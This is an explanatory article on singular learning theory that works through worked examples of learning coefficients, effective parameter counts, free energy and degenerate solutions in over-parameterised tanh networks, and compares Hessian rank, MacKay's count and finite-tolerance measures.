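# Effective parameter count and degenerate solutions in over-parameterised neural networks

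## Background: many weight settings, one function

The effective parameter count of a neural network measures how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, the network's behaviour depends on, rather than how many it contains. The two counts differ because most networks can compute the same function with many different parameter settings. Engineers routinely train networks with more parameters than training examples, and these networks often work well on new data, although textbook parameter counting would predict failure.

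A network's weights are its adjustable numbers. For a fixed architecture, each setting of the weights w = (w₁, …, w_d) determines a function from inputs to outputs, and the parameter-function map takes each setting to its function. Training is a search for weights with a low loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. A solution set is the set of all weight settings that reach the minimum loss, or that compute a given function. An over-parameterised network has more weights than it needs to fit its training data, and usually more than there are data points.

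In the straight-line model y = ax + b, different pairs (a, b) always give different lines, so the parameter-function map is one-to-one, and statisticians call the model identifiable. If the slope is written as a sum of two weights, y = (a₁ + a₂)x + b, the model has three weights instead of two but covers exactly the same lines. Raising a₁ and lowering a₂ by the same amount leaves the line unchanged. The model is now non-identifiable, because a₁ and a₂ cannot be determined separately from any amount of data. Every solution is also degenerate, which means that its weights can change in some way without changing the loss or the function.

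A regular model is identifiable and has an invertible Fisher information matrix at every weight setting. This matrix measures how sharply the model's predictions respond to small changes of the weights in each direction, so if it is invertible, a small change in any direction affects the predictions. A model that fails either condition is singular. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) report in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that the matrix is non-invertible at every nontrivial weight setting in networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. In *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, Watanabe (2022) lists mixture models, matrix factorisations and Markov models alongside neural networks as singular, and regards almost every model that extracts hidden structure as singular too.

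### Why counting weights goes wrong

The classical tool for choosing between models is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which Schwarz published in 1978. It gives each model the score

nL + (d/2) log n,

where n is the number of data points, L is the average loss at the best-fitting weights and d is the number of parameters. The loss here is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the data, and the lowest score wins. The second term is the penalty for complexity. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains it as the price of not knowing the parameters in advance: n data points narrow each parameter down to a range of about 1/√n, so d parameters together end up in a region of volume about n^(−d/2), and minus the logarithm of that volume is (d/2) log n. Every parameter costs half a log n.

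BIC penalises large networks so heavily that it can rank random guessing far above a perfect fit. Suppose a network with a million weights sorts 60,000 images into ten classes and fits every label perfectly. Its penalty is 500,000 × log 60,000, or about 5.5 million. A model with no parameters, which gives each class a probability of one tenth, has no penalty and a total loss of 60,000 × log 10, or about 138,000.

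Large networks trained on real labels often predict new examples well, and bounds based on the number of parameters don't explain why. One could still defend the criterion on the grounds that large networks can memorise. Levine cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which the same kind of network reached zero training error on labels that were pure noise, and a two-layer network with 2n + k weights can fit any labelling of n points with k coordinates each.

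Murfet and colleagues identify a mathematical error in the case against large networks. The derivation of BIC treats the loss near its minimum as a bowl that curves upwards in every direction, and it divides by the determinant of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In a singular model the Hessian at a solution can have zero eigenvalues, each marking a direction that is flat to second order. The determinant is then zero and the formula is undefined. In the three-weight line, data narrow down the sum a₁ + a₂ and the intercept b but not the difference a₁ − a₂, so that direction should add nothing to the penalty for complexity. Watanabe (2024) notes in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* that the rank of the Hessian in trained deep networks is generally far below the number of weights, so flat directions seem to be the norm there.

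### Volume near the minimum

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed from the late 1990s, replaces the parameter count with a measurement of volume. Let K(w) be the amount by which the loss at w exceeds its minimum, where the loss is now averaged over the full data distribution, not only the training examples. The low-loss volume V(ε) is the volume of all weight settings, within some bounded region, for which K(w) is at most ε. The effective parameter count depends on how fast V(ε) shrinks as the tolerance ε goes to zero.

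For a bowl in d dimensions the answer takes two lines. Let K(w) = c₁w₁² + … + c_d w_d² with every c positive. The settings with K ≤ ε fill an ellipsoid whose half-axes have lengths √(ε/c₁), …, √(ε/c_d), and the volume of an ellipsoid is a constant times the product of its half-axes:

V(ε) = constant × ε^(d/2) / √(c₁ ⋯ c_d).

Each curved direction contributes a factor of √ε and so adds 1/2 to the exponent. The curvatures affect only the constant in front. For the line with a redundant weight, the flat direction contributes a fixed length and no factor of ε, so the exponent is 2/2 = 1 rather than the 3/2 that counting weights would give.

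Watanabe's general law covers singular models too, provided the loss is analytic (a convergent power series near every point). As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number, and m is the multiplicity, a whole number between 1 and d. A regular model has λ = d/2 and m = 1. The effective parameter count is therefore 2λ, which equals d for a bowl and 2 for the three-weight line. When the region is a small ball around one solution, the exponent is that solution's local learning coefficient. Over a larger region, the exponent is the smallest local learning coefficient, because the volume around solutions with larger coefficients vanishes faster.

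Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, contrast two losses that each have two weights. The first, w₁² + w₂², is a round bowl. Its low-loss region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1 and the effective count is 2. The second, w₁²w₂⁴, is zero along both axes. On the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, w₁²w₂⁴ ≤ ε means |w₁| ≤ √ε / w₂², and integrating over w₂ gives an area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4 and the effective count is one half. Counting non-zero Hessian eigenvalues at the origin would give zero, because every second derivative vanishes there, even though the loss depends on the weights.

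At ε = 10⁻⁴ the disc has an area of about 0.0003 and the cross-shaped region about 0.76, some 2,400 times as much. At ε = 10⁻⁸ the ratio is about 2.5 million. In general, a smaller λ means more volume at a small tolerance because ε is below 1, so raising it to a smaller power gives a larger number, and the ratio between two such powers grows without limit as ε shrinks. At a larger tolerance, the constants multiplying these powers can reverse the order, and a broad bowl can hold more volume than a narrow degenerate valley.

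The effective parameter count, 2λ, can be a fraction, and for the loss w₁²w₂⁴ it is one half. Lau and colleagues interpret λ as a measure of information. Each time the loss tolerance is halved, about λ more bits are needed to single out the low-loss region within a ball around the solution. This is d/2 bits for a bowl-shaped loss with d weights, but only a quarter of a bit for w₁²w₂⁴. They also prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, unlike the volume of the low-loss region at a fixed tolerance. Murfet and colleagues concede that a fractional count may be disconcerting but maintain that 2λ is the only geometrically meaningful one.

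Fractions turn up in real networks, if small ones. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, works out the case of a network with three weights whose excess loss is

K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴.

Near a solution with b = c = 0 and a ≠ 0, we can replace the coordinate c with s = ab + c, and the loss becomes s² + a²b⁴. The s² term contributes 1/2 to the exponent, b⁴ contributes 1/4, and a contributes nothing, so λ = 3/4. The other solutions do not lower this value, so the network has an effective parameter count of 1.5, although it has three weights.

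Harder cases use a similar method. A theorem of Hironaka guarantees a change of coordinates that turns any analytic loss, piece by piece, into a product u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), while the volume element picks up factors |u₁|^(h₁) ⋯ |u_d|^(h_d). The learning coefficient λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) across all pieces, and m is the largest number of coordinates that attain this minimum in any one piece. Finding the coordinates is laborious, so for most networks researchers estimate λ by sampling weights instead.

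The multiplicity m depends on ties between coordinates, not on the number of solutions. Levine's example, the loss a²b², has the same infinite solution set as w₁²w₂⁴, namely the two axes. In a²b² both coordinates give 1/2, so they tie, and the low-loss area behaves like ε^(1/2) log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. In w₁²w₂⁴ the coordinates give 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and, without a tie, m = 1. The one-weight loss (w² − 1)² has two separate solutions, at 1 and −1, but still has m = 1, because the second solution only doubles the constant c. The first two losses also show that λ depends on how steeply the loss rises away from the solution set, as well as on the set's shape.

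### Free energy and generalisation

Volume matters in Bayesian learning because the learner keeps a probability distribution over all settings of the weights rather than picking a single one. It starts from a prior distribution and multiplies the prior probability of each setting w by exp(−nL_n(w)), where L_n is the average loss on the n data points. Rescaling these products so that they total 1 gives the posterior. The free energy of a region of weight space is minus the logarithm of the region's total before rescaling, so a region with lower free energy holds a larger share of the posterior.

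Watanabe's first result gives the free energy for large n:

F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability.

To leading order this is nL + λ log n, which is BIC with λ in place of d/2. In a rough derivation, multiplying by exp(−nK) nearly eliminates settings whose excess loss is much above 1/n and barely affects those below it. The remaining volume is about V(1/n), or n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), and minus its logarithm gives both correction terms, λ log n and −(m−1) log log n.

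The formula also holds locally, with the loss and the local learning coefficient of one solution, if no nearby solution of equal loss is more degenerate. It can therefore be used to compare two competing solutions inside the same network. *Patterning* (2026) points out that when their losses are equal, the posterior favours the solution with the lower λ, by a free energy difference equal to the difference in λ multiplied by log n. With 10,000 data points and a difference of 5 in λ, the more degenerate solution has an advantage of about 46 in free energy, which means odds of e⁴⁶ to one. A better fit can outweigh this advantage because the formula multiplies the loss by n. In this example, the two solutions would be equally favoured if the less degenerate one had an average loss lower by 0.0046. With a million data points, a difference of 0.00007 would be enough. Degeneracy can therefore outweigh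 a slightly better fit when data are scarce, but the better fit is favoured as data accumulate.

The second result concerns new data. A Bayesian learner predicts by averaging the predictions of all weight settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability. Its generalisation error G_n is the average extra loss of these predictions, on fresh data from the same source, compared with the predictions of the true distribution. If the model can represent the truth exactly, then

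E[G_n] ≈ λ/n.

The expected loss on the next data point equals the expected rise in free energy when that point joins the data. Subtracting the loss that no predictor could avoid leaves λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, or about λ/n. Subtracting one approximation from another is not a proof, but Watanabe proved the result, as *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) records. With 10,000 data points, a regular model with 1,000 parameters has an expected excess loss of 0.05, while a singular model with the same number of parameters and λ = 50 has an expected excess loss of 0.005.

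Both formulas depend on several conditions. The data points must be independent draws from one source. The loss must be analytic, which ReLU networks do not satisfy in general. The prior must give positive weight to the solutions. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice in statistics, is zero at the singular points, and Watanabe notes that under it λ is at least d/2, so the saving disappears. The variance of the excess loss must also stay in proportion to its mean near the solution set. This holds automatically when the model can represent the true distribution, but Lau and colleagues call it unclear whether the condition is reasonable for real data. Finally, n must be large, and the theorems do not specify how large. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) lists this as a limitation of the theory and develops a version for finite n.

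Even when all this holds, λ depends on the model, the true distribution and the prior, and a degenerate solution is not necessarily simple by any independent measure.

### Gradient descent is a different process

Practitioners almost always train large networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) rather than by computing a posterior. SGD repeatedly moves the weights a small step downhill on the loss over a random batch of examples and ends at one setting. Watanabe's theorems do not cover SGD, and Levine lists the connection between the two as an open problem. Using a single setting instead of a Bayesian average can itself change the error. In a regular model, the best-fitting weights and the Bayesian average have the same leading error, (d/2)/n. In a singular model, Murfet and colleagues report that the best-fitting weights have an error of C/n, where C is a different constant, generally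 larger than the Bayesian average's λ.

The solution a network reaches also depends on how it is trained. *Learning the identity* (2026) describes a network that multiplies its input by two factors and has to reproduce the input. The solutions are the pairs of factors with product 1, which form a hyperbola, and the local learning coefficient λ is 1/2 all along it. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no noise, stops where it first meets the curve. SGD drifts along the curve and settles where both factors are 1 or both are −1, the points where its random gradients are smallest on average. Since λ is the same everywhere on the curve, it cannot explain why SGD settles at those two points.

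Some theoretical work supports a bias towards degenerate solutions even without a posterior. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, sees little reason in advance to expect SGD to prefer them, but cites growing empirical evidence that it does. He analyses gradient descent with added random noise of equal strength in all directions, in the limit of small steps. In his heuristic calculation for the loss w₁²w₂⁴, the weights wander along the axis w₁ = 0, where the local learning coefficient is 1/2, until they reach the axis w₂ = 0, where it is 1/4, and then stay on that axis. For general analytic losses, he derives a candidate for the limiting motion with the same bias, but does not prove that training converges to it. His method does not directly extend to ordinary SGD, whose noise varies with direction and position.

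## A network with two weights: three ways to count its parameters

A network with one hidden unit can compute

y = a·tanh(bx),

where b is the weight into the unit, a is the weight out of it, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, use this network, which they take from a textbook by Watanabe, to show how to calculate a learning coefficient by hand. In the version below, both weights lie between −1 and 1, the inputs x are uniform on the same interval, and each observed output equals a target function plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The effective parameter count then depends on the target. It is 2 if the target is a non-zero function of this form and 1 if the target is zero.

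### Two points or a cross

Suppose the target is a₀·tanh(b₀x), with a₀ and b₀ nonzero. The power series of the network's function begins abx − ab³x³/3, so a solution must have ab = a₀b₀ and ab³ = a₀b₀³. Dividing the second equation by the first gives b² = b₀², so the only solutions are (a₀, b₀) and (−a₀, −b₀). These compute the same function because reversing the sign of tanh's input reverses the sign of its output. The loss forms a bowl around each of these two isolated points, where changing either weight raises the loss. Having two bowls instead of one does not affect the exponent λ, which is 1, so the effective parameter count is 2.

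If the target is zero, the network is correct whenever a = 0 or b = 0, and the solution set is a cross made of the two axes. The excess loss is

K = ½a² × average of tanh²(bx) = a²b² × ½ × average of (tanh(bx)/b)².

The factor multiplying a²b² stays between about 0.12 and 0.17 throughout the square, so the network has the same λ = 1/2 and m = 2 as the loss a²b² in the background section. Its effective parameter count is 1. Wei and Lau obtain the same values with weights and inputs between 0 and 1.

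The area near the cross can be calculated directly. Take the settings with |ab| at most δ, where δ is proportional to the square root of the loss tolerance ε. In the quarter of the square where both weights are positive, settings with a below δ fill an area of δ. For larger a, the weight b can go up to δ/a, which adds δ ln(1/δ). All four quarters together give

area = 4δ(1 + ln 1/δ).

At δ = 0.1 the area is 1.32, or 33% of the square. At δ = 0.01 it is 0.22, or 5.6%, so it shrinks about sixfold. A disc of radius δ around an isolated solution shrinks a hundredfold over the same range, from 0.031 to 0.00031. Without the logarithm, the area around the cross would shrink tenfold. The logarithm comes from the origin, where the two arms meet. Near any other point of the cross, the low-loss region is a strip whose width is proportional to δ, so m = 1 there.

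For a Bayesian learner with 10,000 data points, the complexity penalty λ log n − (m − 1) log log n is about 9.2 when the target is non-zero and 2.4 when it is zero. For large enough n, the expected excess loss on new data is about 1/n in the first case and 1/(2n) in the second. The zero function, which is simpler, has more low-loss volume around it, and a Bayesian learner predicts it more accurately. However, these figures compare two learning problems, not two candidate solutions for the same data.

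As long as tanh(bx) is close to bx, gradient flow on the zero target keeps a² − b² nearly constant, so weights that start at (0.8, 0.5) move to a point near (0.6, 0) and stop there. Gradient descent reaches the origin only from starting points where |a| and |b| are almost equal. A Bayesian posterior, by contrast, places a slowly growing share of its probability near the origin as data accumulate. This difference does not affect the predictions, because the network outputs zero at every point on the cross.

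### The rank of the Hessian

The rank of the Hessian is the number of its non-zero eigenvalues, which is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves. At the isolated solutions the rank is 2, equal to 2λ. On an arm of the cross, away from the origin, the loss curves across the arm and is flat along it, so the rank is 1, again equal to 2λ. At the origin all the second derivatives are zero, so the rank is 0, while 2λ is still 1.

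*DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, a tutorial, dismisses a count of zero in such a case as ridiculous. RLCT stands for real log canonical threshold, another name for the learning coefficient. The tutorial adds that the rank can be trusted if a change of coordinates turns the loss into a sum of squares in r coordinates and leaves the remaining coordinates free. In that case 2λ = r, which is the rank.

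In general, the rank is only a lower bound on 2λ, and Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues use it as one in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024), which proposes 2λ as an indicator of a model's complexity, notes that the number of weights is an upper bound. At the origin of the two-weight network, the bounds are 0 and 2, and 2λ is 1.

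The rank also counts a barely curved direction the same as a sharply curved one. For the target 0.5·tanh(0.5x), the Hessian has rank 2 at each solution, but its eigenvalues are about 0.138 and 0.000063. The second is some 2,200 times smaller because a·tanh(bx) is close to the straight line abx at this scale, so raising one weight and lowering the other hardly changes the function if the product ab stays the same. Gradient descent would quickly find weights with a product near 0.25 and then approach the exact solution about 2,200 times more slowly.

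### MacKay's count

MacKay (1991), in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, applied to neural networks a count that gives such a direction partial credit. His article *Bayesian interpolation* presents it for the problem of fitting a curve to noisy data, and credits the framework to Gull and Skilling. If h₁, h₂, … are the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the total training loss, the count is

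γ = h₁/(h₁ + α) + h₂/(h₂ + α) + …,

where α is the precision of the prior, meaning one divided by its variance. Each term is the share of the prior's uncertainty that the data have removed in one direction. Before any data arrive, the variance in every direction is 1/α. If the loss is quadratic with curvature h, the data reduce the variance to 1/(h + α), and the proportion removed is 1 − α/(h + α), or h/(h + α). A direction with h far above α adds almost 1 to the count, and one with h far below α adds almost nothing.

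The total loss is a sum over n data points, so the eigenvalues of its Hessian grow in proportion to n, and the count grows with them. For the target 0.5·tanh(0.5x), with a Gaussian prior of variance 1 in place of the hard limits on the weights, the count is 0.94 at 100 data points, 1.24 at 5,000 and 1.86 at 100,000. It reaches 1.5 only at about 16,000 points, when the data have halved the prior uncertainty in the weak direction.

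| Solution | Hessian rank | MacKay's count at n = 5,000 | 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target 0.5·tanh(0.5x), either solution | 2 | 1.24 | 2 |
| Target zero, at a = 0 and b = 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Target zero, at the origin | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, 5,000 data points determine little more than the product of the two weights, so MacKay's count of 1.24 describes the network better than a count of 2. The bottom row shows a defect that MacKay's count shares with the rank, because both use only second derivatives. The derivation also assumes that the posterior is close to a Gaussian. Wei and Lau plot the posterior of this network and find it far from Gaussian at 5,000 data points, even when the target is non-zero. In the example here, the quadratic approximation without the prior would give the weak direction a standard deviation of about 1.8, although the whole square of allowed weights is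 only 2 across.

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived the formula for modern networks under the name effective dimensionality. They trace close relatives of it to work on smooth curve fitting in 1979 and image reconstruction in 1989. Their argument for it starts with linear models. If a linear model has k weights and n data points, with n smaller than k, the weights can move in at least k − n independent directions without changing any training prediction.

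They then looked for similar directions in a small classifier with 2,181 weights, trained on 1,000 points arranged in two interleaved spirals. They moved its weights a distance of about 10, half the length of the weight vector, along the 500 directions with the least curvature, and the classifier still labelled every point as before. Moving the weights 0.1 along the three most curved directions visibly shifted the boundary between the classes.

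Their best-known result concerns double descent. As a network gets wider, its loss on test data often falls, then rises around the width at which the network can just fit its training data, and then falls again. The number of weights increases throughout, so it cannot explain the second fall. Maddox and colleagues trained versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, at many widths on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Among the networks with a training loss below 0.1, effective dimensionality fell with width and had a correlation of 0.94 with test loss. In a second experiment, which varied both the depth and width of convolutional networks, the correlation was 0.93. Maddox and colleagues suggest that flat regions take up more volume in wider networks, so SGD finds them more easily.

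The evidence is weaker than these correlations make it look. Maddox and colleagues calculated the count from 100 eigenvalues, so it could not exceed 100, and in the double-descent experiment it ranged from about 80 to 94. They justify leaving out the other eigenvalues by saying that most are close to zero, but the included ones contribute more than 0.8 each on average, so the next few hundred probably contribute something too. The logarithm of the path norm, a rival measure calculated from the sizes of the weights along every route through the network, did about as well, with the higher correlation in three of the six comparisons they report. The correlations also don't cover networks that fit their training data badly.

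Another weakness of the formula is that the eigenvalues of the Hessian depend on how the network is parameterised. If the two-weight network used a weight b′ with b = 10b′, the curvature in that direction would be 100 times as large. With α unchanged, the count would rise although the network could compute the same functions. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge this and compare only networks with the same parameterisation. The learning coefficient can be compared across parameterisations, and it remains correct at the origin. However, 2λ describes only the limit of unlimited data and ignores curvatures that make a large difference at any realistic n.

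### Counting at a finite tolerance

The jump in 2λ from 1 to 2 as soon as the target departs from zero is a feature of that limit. A learner with limited data cannot distinguish a target of 0.001·tanh(0.001x) from zero. Watanabe and Amari, in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, worked out what happens in between for a related model,

y = a(b₁e₁(x) + … + b_N e_N(x)),

where the functions e₁, …, e_N are uncorrelated and have the same average size. Its N + 1 weights cover the same functions as a regular model with N weights. They let the target shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so that it always stays on the edge of detectability, and calculated the Bayesian learner's expected excess loss multiplied by 2n. In a regular model this product is the number of parameters.

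For a target of zero, the product is 1 for every N. As the target grows, the product approaches N, but not always steadily. With N = 2, the product rises above 2 once the target's size passes 2.8/√n, and with N = 3, it is above 3 for sizes between 3.8/√n and 6.8/√n. In these ranges the redundant weight makes predictions worse. With N of 4 or more, the product stays below N for every target, so a Bayesian learner predicts better with the redundant weight than with the regular model. This advantage is largest for targets near zero and shrinks as they grow.

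Bushnaq and colleagues propose a count that can vary in this way and applies to any trained network. They want to reverse-engineer networks, and for that purpose they find three faults in the local learning coefficient. First, it is defined only at a minimum of the loss, where training rarely ends. Second, it can treat different functions as one, because two classifiers that each get 5% of images wrong may have the same loss while making different mistakes. Third, it detects only exact degeneracy, although two networks might carry out the same algorithm and differ only by leftover noise from training.

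Their behavioural loss deals with the first two of these faults. It measures how far the outputs of a network with weights w are from those of the trained network, whose weights are w\*:

L_B(w) = average over the training inputs of ‖f(x, w) − f(x, w\*)‖².

The behavioural loss is zero at w\* by construction, wherever training stopped, and is zero at other weights only if the network's outputs match those at w\* on every training input. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the squared distance with a measure of the difference between probability distributions. The behavioural loss gives a learning coefficient at least as high as the training loss does, because matching outputs is a stricter condition than matching training loss. It still cannot distinguish two functions that agree on the training inputs and differ on all others.

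To handle approximate degeneracy, they stop short of the limit ε → 0 and define the learning coefficient at a tolerance as

λ(ε) = ε × d/dε log V(ε).

This is the slope of the low-loss volume against tolerance on a log-log plot. If V(ε) is exactly proportional to a power of ε, the slope equals that power at every tolerance. The effective parameter count at tolerance ε is N_eff(ε) = 2λ_B(ε), where the subscript B means that the volume comes from the behavioural loss.

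Their example has a single weight w and the loss

L = c²w² + w⁴,

with c much smaller than 1. The two terms are equal at |w| = c, where the loss is 2c⁴, so the behaviour changes at a tolerance of order c⁴. Well above it the fourth power dominates, the condition L ≤ ε means |w| ≤ ε^(1/4), and

V ≈ 2ε^(1/4), so λ(ε) ≈ 1/4.

Well below it the square dominates, the condition becomes |w| ≤ ε^(1/2)/c, and

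V ≈ 2ε^(1/2)/c, so λ(ε) ≈ 1/2.

Both expressions give a volume of 2c at ε = c⁴, so the two pieces of the curve meet there. With c = 0.1, the count 2λ(ε) is 0.52 at a tolerance of 0.01 and 0.99 at a tolerance of one millionth. The ordinary learning coefficient corresponds to a count of 1 for any nonzero c, however small.

The same calculation can be carried out for the two-weight network. For the loss a²b², which has the shape of the zero-target problem, the area formula gives

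2λ(ε) = ℓ/(1 + ℓ), with ℓ = ½ ln(1/ε).

The count is 0.70 at a tolerance of 0.01, 0.82 at 0.0001 and 0.93 at 10⁻¹². It approaches 1 very slowly because of the logarithm in the volume. For the target 0.5·tanh(0.5x), the low-loss region at a tolerance of about 0.001 is a band around the curve ab = 0.25, and the count is close to 1. The excess loss along this curve stays below about 0.00015. The band breaks up into two ellipses around the exact solutions only at finer tolerances, and by 10⁻⁷ the count is close to 2.

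Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that a non-redundant description of a network, accurate up to noise of size ε, would need N_eff(ε) parameters. This is hard to take literally for the zero target, because no description can have 0.70 parameters and the zero function needs none.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that how to choose ε is an open problem, and recommend setting it according to the question at hand. For comparing networks trained on the same task from different random starts, a sensible tolerance might be about as large as the variation between those networks. The choice is more definite for a Bayesian learner, because n data points nearly eliminate weight settings whose excess loss is much above 1/n. This is why MacKay's count and the finite-tolerance count agree for the target 0.5·tanh(0.5x), with both close to 1 at 1,000 data points and close to 2 at ten million. There is no comparable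 rule for choosing the tolerance when a network is trained by SGD.

The forum post *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* argues that only the finite-tolerance count matters in networks of realistic size. It uses a larger version of the zero-target problem, with 128 tanh units and 256 weights. The post expands the network's function as a series of standard polynomials and shows that the higher terms are so small that n data points reveal only about (log n)² of them. In its sampling experiment, the measured λ grew roughly as (log n)², although the post warns that such sampling is unreliable at fine tolerances.

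The post nevertheless overstates how far realistic data are from the limit. Wei and Lau quote an exact formula by Aoyagi and Watanabe for H tanh units with a target of zero,

λ = (H + i² + i)/(4i + 2),

where i is the largest whole number whose square is at most H. One unit gives λ = 1/2, as before. For 128 units i is 11 and λ is about 5.65, so the limiting effective count is about 11 out of 256 weights. The post assumes a much higher limit, and its claim that reaching the limit would take an astronomical amount of data rests on that figure.

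The choice of tolerance can change which of two solutions ranks as more degenerate. At ε = 0.01, the one-weight loss c²w² + w⁴ with c = 0.1 has a lower count than the two-weight loss a²b², 0.52 against 0.70. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the one-weight loss has the higher count, 0.99 against 0.87.

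## Redundant hidden units: where the free weights come from

A network with one hidden layer of h tanh units and a single output computes

y = a₁tanh(b₁·x) + … + a_h tanh(b_h·x),

where x is a list of inputs, b_i is the list of weights into unit i, and a_i is the weight out of it. The two-weight network is the case with one unit and one input. A larger network can have more hidden units than its target function needs, and the weights of the spare units are then partly free.

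### Copies of a solution

Swapping two hidden units, together with their weights, leaves the sum unchanged. Reversing the sign of every weight into and out of one unit also leaves it unchanged, as in the two-weight network. There are h! orders of the units and 2^h patterns of signs, so a solution that needs all its units has 2^h·h! copies, counting itself. For 100 units, this is about 10¹⁸⁸ copies.

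These symmetries make the network non-identifiable but do not lower its effective parameter count. The copies are separate points, so at small tolerances they multiply the low-loss volume V(ε) by 10¹⁸⁸ without changing the exponent λ. They lower the free energy by 433, the natural logarithm of their number, however many data points there are. A continuous family of solutions does lower the effective parameter count, because it removes directions in which the loss rises.

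### How a unit becomes redundant

A tanh network is reducible if a hidden unit has an outgoing weight of zero, if a unit has a constant output, or if two units are duplicates, meaning that their incoming weights and biases are equal or exactly opposite. In each case, a network with fewer units can compute the same function. Sussmann (1992), in *Uniqueness of the Weights for Minimal Feedforward Nets with a Given Input-Output Map*, proved that if none of these conditions holds, no smaller network computes the function, and the only networks of the same size that do are the 2^h·h! copies made by reordering the h hidden units and flipping the signs of their weights and biases.

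*Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* (Orhan and Pitkow, 2017) describes which weights become free when hidden units are redundant. When a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any values. When the incoming weights are all zero, a unit without a bias outputs zero, so its outgoing weight is free. When two units have equal incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the function, so one can rise if the other falls by the same amount.

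### Counting the pinned weights

A network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units, one output and no biases has 11 weights per hidden unit, or 1,100 in total. If the target function needs only two hidden units, the other 98 are spare. The solution set has several branches, depending on what makes each spare unit redundant. A spare unit with a zero outgoing weight has ten free weights and one pinned weight, meaning one that cannot move without changing the function. A spare unit with zero incoming weights has only one free weight, and so does a duplicate of a working unit.

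On the largest branch, therefore, all 98 spare units have outgoing weights of zero, which leaves their 980 incoming weights free. The 22 weights of the working units and the 98 zero weights are pinned, for a total of 120. If the target needs ten units, 900 weights are free and 110 + 90 = 200 are pinned. Each further unit that the target needs pins another ten weights.

At a typical point of the largest branch, the loss curves upwards in the 120 pinned directions and is flat in the other 980, so twice the local learning coefficient is exactly 120. λ for the whole weight space is the smallest local value, and smaller values can occur where branches cross, so 120 and 200 are upper bounds on 2λ. These bounds alone don't prove that the simpler function has the lower count, because one true value could be further below its bound than the other.

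A function that needs all 100 units has 2λ = 1,100. It has many more copies than the two-unit function, whose largest branch has only 39,600 copies, one for each choice of working units and signs. But the two exponents differ by at least 490. If the other constants in the volumes were equal, that difference would outweigh the extra copies at any tolerance below about 0.4.

### Where branches cross

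With one input, the crossings greatly reduce λ. For 100 tanh units and a target of zero, Aoyagi and Watanabe's exact formula gives λ = 5, an effective count of 10. Setting all the outgoing weights to zero would fix 100 parameters.

A volume calculation shows where the saving comes from. In the power series of the network's function, the coefficient of xᵐ, for odd m, is a constant times

a₁b₁ᵐ + … + a₁₀₀b₁₀₀ᵐ.

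To keep the loss near ε, each of these coefficients has to be at most about ε^(1/2). Restricting all 100 incoming weights to sizes below ε^(1/40) reduces the volume by a factor of ε^(100/40), or ε^2.5, and makes every coefficient with m of 21 or more small enough. For each odd power m from 1 to 19, the small incoming weights contribute a factor of ε^(m/40), so a combination of outgoing weights has to be at most about ε^(1/2 − m/40). These ten constraints reduce the volume by another factor of ε^2.5. The total volume is ε⁵, far larger than the ε⁵⁰ obtained by making every outgoing weight small.

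*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) extends this to more inputs and outputs and to targets that need some of the hidden units. (The three layers are the inputs, the hidden units and the outputs.) The bound counts the power series coefficients that have to vanish, starting with those of lowest degree. The count stops when the degrees of the counted coefficients add up to the number of incoming weights of the spare units, or when the number of coefficients reaches the number of those units' outgoing weights, whichever happens first. Adding the number of weights of the working units to this count gives an upper bound on 2λ.

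With one input, there is one monomial of each odd degree. If two of 100 units are working, the total degree is limited to 98. This covers the first nine monomials, whose degrees sum to 81, and 17/19 of the tenth. Adding the four weights of the working units gives a bound of 13.9. With ten inputs, there are ten monomials of degree 1 and 220 of degree 3. The 98 monomials required then have a total degree of only 274, against a limit of 980, and the bound is 98 + 22 = 120, the same as the number of pinned weights. Shrinking the ten incoming weights of each spare unit reduces the volume by more than it saves. With ten inputs and one output, the limit takes effect only at about 157,000 spare units.

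| Inputs | Units needed, out of 100 | Total weights | Pinned on the largest branch | Kurumadani's bound on 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 200 | 102 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 200 | 110 | 29.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,100 | 120 | 120 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,100 | 200 | 200 |

The one-input values are exact, because they agree with a formula Aoyagi derived earlier for tanh. With one input, the simpler function has the lower count, and the gap of 15.6 is about twice the gap between the pinned weights.

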